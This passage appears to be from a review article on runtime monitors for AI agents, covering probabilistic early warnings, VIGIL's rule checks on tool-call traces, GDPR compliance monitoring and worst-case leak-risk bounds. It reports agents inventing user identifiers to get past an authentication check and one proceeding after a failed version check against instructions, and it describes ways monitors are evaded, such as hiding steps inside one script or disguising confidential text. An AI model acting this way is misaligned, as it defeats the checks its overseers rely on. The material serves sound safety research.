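| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting makes any agent safer because a halted agent does nothing. Halting runs at random until only 2.6% were unsafe would still leave about 3.8% of tasks completed. With ProbGuard the figure is 10.4%, which is better but still more loss than most owners would accept. Warning the agent instead is more useful, since it removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. But ProbGuard learned its chain from runs recorded before deployment, and an agent that has just read a warning may behave differently, so the chain's later forecasts are less reliable.

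Wang and colleagues measured the published lead times and false-alarm rates on Apollo, not on a language model. Apollo is driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written logic. They tested the monitor on seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, and separately on safe runs.

| θ | Safe runs with an alarm | Shortest lead time | Median lead time | Longest lead time |
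|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s |

The monitor gave a warning before the violation in every scenario. But the longest lead time, 38.66 seconds, came with a threshold that also flagged every safe run, and raising an alarm at the start of every run would do at least as well. Only the threshold θ = 0.3 looks usable. At that setting, the monitor gave less than a second's warning in three of the seven scenarios. In one of those, it gave 0.01 seconds, which is shorter than the time a single check takes (about 0.1 seconds).

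For the household agent, computing the probability from scratch took 430 milliseconds per decision. Looking it up in a table took 5 to 28 milliseconds with up to 16 states and less than 50 milliseconds with 32. These lookup times are short compared with the time a language model needs to choose an action.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and gives the early-warning result its lowest certainty rating, because that result rests on one study in narrow domains. The review also mentions AgentGuard, which learns an MDP while the agent runs. Learning during the run could keep the model up to date when the agent's behaviour changes, but the monitor may also come to treat drift as normal.

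### Exact rules on tool calls

Many rules for agents can be enforced without a forecast, such as requiring an agent to validate a result before using it or ask for confirmation before deleting a file. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces such rules for "skills", packages of instructions and tools that an agent can load.

VIGIL turns every tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. A rule can forbid an event, require one event before another, or require a later response. It can also require two events to involve the same object. In one example, an agent estimates how a car's camera has moved and uses the estimate to find moving objects in the video. The rule requires the agent to validate this estimate before using it. The agent validates only the final result, so the trace breaks the rule even though each call looks normal by itself.

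VIGIL detects a broken rule by giving a constraint solver the facts of the trace and the condition that the rule imposes on each event. If the facts contradict the condition, the trace breaks the rule, and the solver identifies the event responsible. VIGIL can block a forbidden call, or one that lacks a required earlier step, before it runs. If the agent could still fulfil a duty later in the run, VIGIL checks that duty when the run ends, as in finite-trace semantics.

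Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec and Progent, which check each call as the agent proposes it, and with a language model that read the whole trace. They labelled the runs by hand. For one of the two sources, a language model first picked out candidates.

| Monitor | Violations detected, out of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
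| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage comes from connecting events across the trace. The two monitors performed almost equally on AgentDojo, a benchmark where a single call usually reveals the violation. VIGIL detected 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the language model detected 297 with 34.

The solver reasons exactly from inputs that can be wrong. A language model translates the written instructions into formal rules, and it sometimes changes their meaning. One instruction restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. VIGIL can also miss violations when a script does several things inside one call. In one run, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but the trace showed only that the agent had run the script.

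Translation is also the slowest step, taking 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds that VIGIL needs per trace. The solver takes 0.27 seconds. Engineers could translate each skill's rules once and reuse them, which would also let a person check the translation.

In a test closer to practice, Li and colleagues ran skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, with dummy versions of the external tools. VIGIL raised alarms in 44 of 216 runs, and 34 of the alarms were real. In one of these runs, the agent had instructions to stop if a command-line program was out of date, but it went ahead after the version check failed. In another case, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, so the agent kept submitting jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

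About 77% of these alarms were real because violations were common, occurring in at least 16% of runs. If only one run in 1,000 broke a rule, about 1% of alarms would be real at the error rates from the labelled test.

### What agreement between three programs proves

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, monitor four requirements of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. An agent must have consent where the law requires it, use data only for declared purposes, use no more data than it needs, and disclose nothing about a person who has asked for erasure. The last rule is

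G (*erasure*(s) → G ¬*mentions*(s))

where s is the person. At runtime, the monitor looks for a mention of s that follows an erasure request. The consent rule accepts only consent recorded by the application, so an agent cannot send marketing emails just because a user claims to have agreed yesterday.

Kahani and colleagues wrote the policy in three forms: a Python program that blocks calls, a version in the policy language Rego for auditors, and formulas in a temporal logic for the monitoring tool MonPoly. The Python program's results matched MonPoly's on all 400 traces they compared and the Rego version's on all 720.

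This is good evidence that the Python program implements the written policy faithfully, at least on traces like these, but not that the policy itself is right. If the delivery robot's owner wrote "four steps" instead of "three" in the charger rule, three correct implementations would agree on every trace, and all of them would miss a robot that arrived one step late. The comparison also can't reveal wrong labels, because all three programs receive the same ones.

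A separate test checked the policy against the law. GPT-4o-mini, given the text of the GDPR articles, classified 251 runs that broke the policy. It classified 88% of them as violations, but only 71% of those about consent. The model may have been wrong, but Kahani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real ambiguity about when consent is necessary. Testing the three programs against each other would not have revealed this disagreement.

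They then configured four agents never to refuse a request and attacked them with prompts designed to cause violations. With perfect labels, the monitor blocked every violation and flagged no harmless dialogues. This mainly confirms the monitor's logic, because the program that judged whether an attack had succeeded used the same policy and trace as the monitor. A typical privacy filter does much worse on rules that depend on earlier events. Microsoft's Presidio, which detects personal data in single messages, let 98% of attacks on a shopping agent's consent rule succeed.

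The results depend heavily on the labels. Randomly removing 10% of the labels for types of personal data made the monitor miss up to 12% of the violations, depending on the agent and the rule. Removing half of the labels made it miss up to 60%. Adding wrong labels at a rate of 10% caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless dialogues. Checking an event took about 2 microseconds, so a deployment could spend much more time on getting the labels right.

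### Bounding the risk when detectors can err

Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the uncertainty in the labels instead of rounding each one to true or false. In their example, an agent tries to send text based on two messages to an outside service, which is forbidden if either message concerns a particular company. A detector estimates the probability that each message concerns the company as 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that treats anything below 0.5 as false would allow the agent to send the text.

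The probability that at least one message concerns the company is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The detector does not provide the last term, which depends on how the two facts are related.

| Relation between the two facts | Both true | At least one true |
|---|---|---|
| The second is true only if the first is | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Independent | 0.1125 | 0.5875 |
| Never both true | 0 | 0.70 |

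The worst-case risk is 0.70. If the owner allows a risk of at most 0.6, a monitor that assumes independence lets the call through, and one that uses the worst case blocks it.

When a rule requires two facts to be true together, the risk is highest if they coincide as often as possible. Suppose an agent removes confidential data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to a supplier. The first file is confidential with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is confidential with probability 0.2. The first file causes a leak only if it is confidential and the removal fails. The probability of this is at most 0.1, which it reaches if the removal fails only on confidential files. The second file adds at most 0.2, so the worst-case risk is 0.3, compared with 0.272 if the three events are independent.

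The difference can be much larger when an agent uses the same tool repeatedly. If each run of the removal tool fails with probability 0.1 and the agent runs it twice on one file, assuming independence gives a 0.01 probability that both runs fail. But if the second run always misses any phrase the first run missed, the true probability is still 0.1.

For longer traces, Solko-Breslin and colleagues write the rules in Datalog, a language of if-then rules, and search for the combination of probabilities with the highest risk. With *n* uncertain facts, an exact search has to consider 2ⁿ combinations, so they keep only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. The resulting optimisation problem can be solved in polynomial time. Its solution may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it, provided that the detectors' probabilities are correct.

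On two benchmarks of agent traces, this took 0.22 and 0.30 seconds on average. On the first, with a risk limit of 0.5, the method blocked every trace whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit and no others, while a simulation that assumed independence caught only 70% of them. This shows that the approximation is close to the exact bound. It does not measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent, because the test used that bound as its standard and the researchers generated the detectors' probabilities at random. They also left out traces with more than 12 facts and rules, because the exact bound was too slow to compute for them.

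The bound may become useless on long traces. If an agent merges 20 files and each is confidential with probability 0.05, the worst-case risk is 1, although the risk would be 0.64 if the files' confidentiality were independent. Engineers can lower the bound if they know how some of the facts are related. They also have to describe by hand what each tool does to confidential data, which they cannot do in advance for programs that the agent writes. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot influence the detectors' errors. An attacker who disguises confidential text so that the detector misses it would make the calculated risk too low.

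### What the agent does after a block

A language model may look for a way past a rule that blocks it, whereas a delivery robot that cannot enter a zone will usually stop or go round it. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with two open-weight models on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' transactions. The monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. The review also gives this result its lowest certainty rating, because no independent study has reproduced the figures.

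The outcome may depend on how the monitor responds. Agent-C, another system in the review, steers the model towards a permitted call while the model is generating its answer. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. These figures come from retail and airline tasks with their own rules, so they do not show that Agent-C would solve the problem on τ-Bench.

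Some guardrails for agents are already in commercial use. The review lists LlamaFirewall, which Meta runs in production. It combines a detector for malicious prompts, an audit of the agent's reasoning and a check of the code the agent writes. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it reduced the success rate of attacks by 90%, to 1.75%. The benchmark does not measure how many attacks succeed, or how many harmless requests the system blocks, in Meta's own products.
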